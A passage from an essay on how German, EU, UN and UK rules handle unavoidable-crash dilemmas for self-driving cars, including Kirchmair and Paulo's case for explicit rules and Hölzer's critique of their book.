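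Suppose a car can't stop before reaching five people in the road and can avoid them only by hitting a man on the pavement. The duty to reduce harm seems to favour swerving. The ordinance doesn't require swerving, since that would endanger the man, but it doesn't expressly forbid it either. The Mercedes rule doesn't help, because everyone at risk is outside the car.

The ordinance also distributes risk by normally limiting vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers to an acceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared. If this limit covers braking too, as its purpose suggests, a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h needs about 14.5 metres to stop, compared with about 5 metres at the 7 metres per second squared used in earlier examples. The vehicle may exceed the limit depending on the danger to passengers and to people outside, so somebody has to decide how likely a collision with a pedestrian must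 be before the shuttle brakes hard enough to throw a standing passenger to the floor.

### A rule against swerving into someone

European Union rules from 2022 on approving fully automated vehicles resemble the German ones. They prohibit weighting lives by personal characteristics and ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside. Under the rules, a car should also take road users' vulnerability into account when it tries to avoid or soften a collision. This makes sense for a pedestrian facing a car, but vulnerability isn't always easy to separate from personal characteristics. Old people are more likely to die in a collision, and a car that protected them for that reason would arguably be weighting lives by age.

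UN Regulation 157 comes closer to settling the standard crash dilemma. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car but require a person to take over when asked. Hölzer sets out the three conditions under which such a car may swerve to avoid an imminent collision:

- swerving is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking;
- it does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path;
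- it does not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard.

A car that obeys the second condition can't save five people by swerving into one. The regulation therefore contains a kind of selection rule, which matches Lawlor's policy and Thomson's later view of the bystander. It doesn't require the car to identify anyone's age or status, although the car must predict what would happen on each path. Strictly, the regulation doesn't apply to cars that never hand control back to a person. Hölzer thinks this distinction makes little practical difference in an emergency, since asking someone to take over a moment before impact is useless.

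### Setting a standard for driving in general

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. The Act itself contains no ranking of potential victims. In summer 2025 the government was still gathering evidence on what the principles should contain, and it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

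The comparison with a careful and competent driver is more useful before an emergency than during one. Such a driver slows down near a school, keeps her distance from cyclists and brakes when someone steps into the road. If she can't stop in time, few people have a settled view of what a competent driver should do next.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations has also adopted a general standard. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), its June 2026 regulation for fully driverless systems uses a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the regulation as number 185, and its scope includes passenger and goods vehicles.

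A standard based on overall safety can hide who bears the remaining risk. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year, 20 of them cyclists, and self-driving cars would kill 60, including 25 cyclists. Roads would be much safer overall but more dangerous for cyclists. Hölzer warns that judging cars only by the number of accidents carries the risk of shifts like this.

In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended that self-driving cars reduce inequalities in how well road users are protected, if necessary by behaving differently around pedestrians and cyclists. The group declined to prescribe an answer to every dilemma, partly because it may be hard for a car to detect when ordinary risk reduction has become a dilemma. It suggested that a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash can be ethically acceptable if it follows from how the car distributes risk all the time,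 with the aim of making roads safer and protection more equal. It also wanted the public involved in deciding how to handle dilemmas. The recommendations aren't binding, and the group didn't specify how many extra deaths among car occupants would be acceptable in order to protect cyclists better.

### Paulo and Kirchmair's case for explicit rules

Kirchmair argues in a 2023 article that legislators have stopped too soon. He starts from the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to take reasonable precautions against lethal dangers they know about. If a state forbids cars from protecting the larger group, it lets more people die. If it requires them to, it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller group. If it does neither, companies decide, and he thinks they have no right to. He leans towards protecting the larger group, partly because road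 users who didn't know which group they would be in should prefer that policy. He also stresses that a car compares probabilities of harm and rarely chooses a certain death.

Kirchmair's argument shows that a state needs to justify leaving the matter open. It is less successful in showing which rule the state should adopt, since he concedes that the Convention arguably neither requires nor forbids protecting the larger group. The appeal to ignorance also faces Hübner and White's objection about the survival lottery.

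*Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), by Norbert Paulo and Kirchmair, proposes a procedure for choosing rules. As Hölzer describes it, policymakers collect public preferences, filter out those that reflect bias or bad survey design, and compare the rest with established moral theories. The better a policy fits both, the more support it has. If the result is unclear, policymakers use human rights to decide. On age, for instance, Paulo and Kirchmair found the public divided, and thought that Kantian ethics would prohibit any distinction while utilitarianism would favour the young. The right not to suffer discrimination then becomes the deciding reason to ignore age.

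They conclude that a car may redirect itself towards fewer people, as in Thomson's bystander case, but may not use someone as an obstacle. In their example, an empty car with failed brakes is about to hit five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a small car with one passenger into its path. They think this would be wrong, like pushing the man off the footbridge. Their rules for legislators include reducing risk, saving the greatest number and limiting deliberate killing. They also want regulation to give machines more precise instructions than people need.

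Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote his review as a doctoral student, has several objections to the book. It treats the preference for saving more people as perhaps its most important finding. It cites Bigman and Gray for the claim that 81.6% kept that preference even when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer thinks the book reversed the figures, and that in the second study 81.6% wanted the two groups treated equally. If he is right, the book loses a central part of its evidence.

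He also notes that Paulo and Kirchmair set probabilities aside when defending trolley dilemmas but insist on them when advising legislators. A law requiring cars to protect the larger group would have to specify how certain the count must be and how much risk a car may impose on the smaller group. Until cars can estimate these probabilities reliably, Hölzer wants them to brake. He claims that this fits Paulo and Kirchmair's own rules. It fits their rules about reducing risk and limiting deliberate killing, but it conflicts with saving the greatest number if a car brakes and hits five people when it could have hit one. Human rights can't easily resolve that conflict, since everyone in both groups has a right to life.

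### What manufacturers still have to decide

Some places have allowed self-driving cars on their roads with even less guidance. Kirchmair found no federal or state law on moral dilemmas in the United States, although California had received 486 reports of collisions involving these cars by July 2022. Governments can therefore allow the cars without a rule for choosing whom to harm in an unavoidable crash, but this doesn't settle whether they should.

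| Rules | What they settle about unavoidable harm | What they leave to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| German Act and ordinance | People before property, no weighting by personal characteristics, no priority for occupants | Whether numbers count, and whether to swerve when this endangers someone |
| EU approval rules of 2022 | No weighting by personal characteristics, no priority for occupants | Whether numbers count, and how much weight vulnerability gets |
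| UN Regulation 157 | No swerving into another road user | How to predict whether a swerve would be as safe as braking |
| UK Act of 2024 | No ranking of victims in the Act itself | Any choice between victims that the safety principles don't cover |

German manufacturers also influence how regulators check their decisions. Under the ordinance, the manufacturer compiles a catalogue of test scenarios and the authority bases its selection on that catalogue, though the authority must also test the vehicle in real traffic. A manufacturer has little reason to include a scenario in which every result looks bad. The wording of the Act and ordinance would allow one approved car to be programmed to brake and another to swerve when approaching the same five people in the road and the same man on the pavement.
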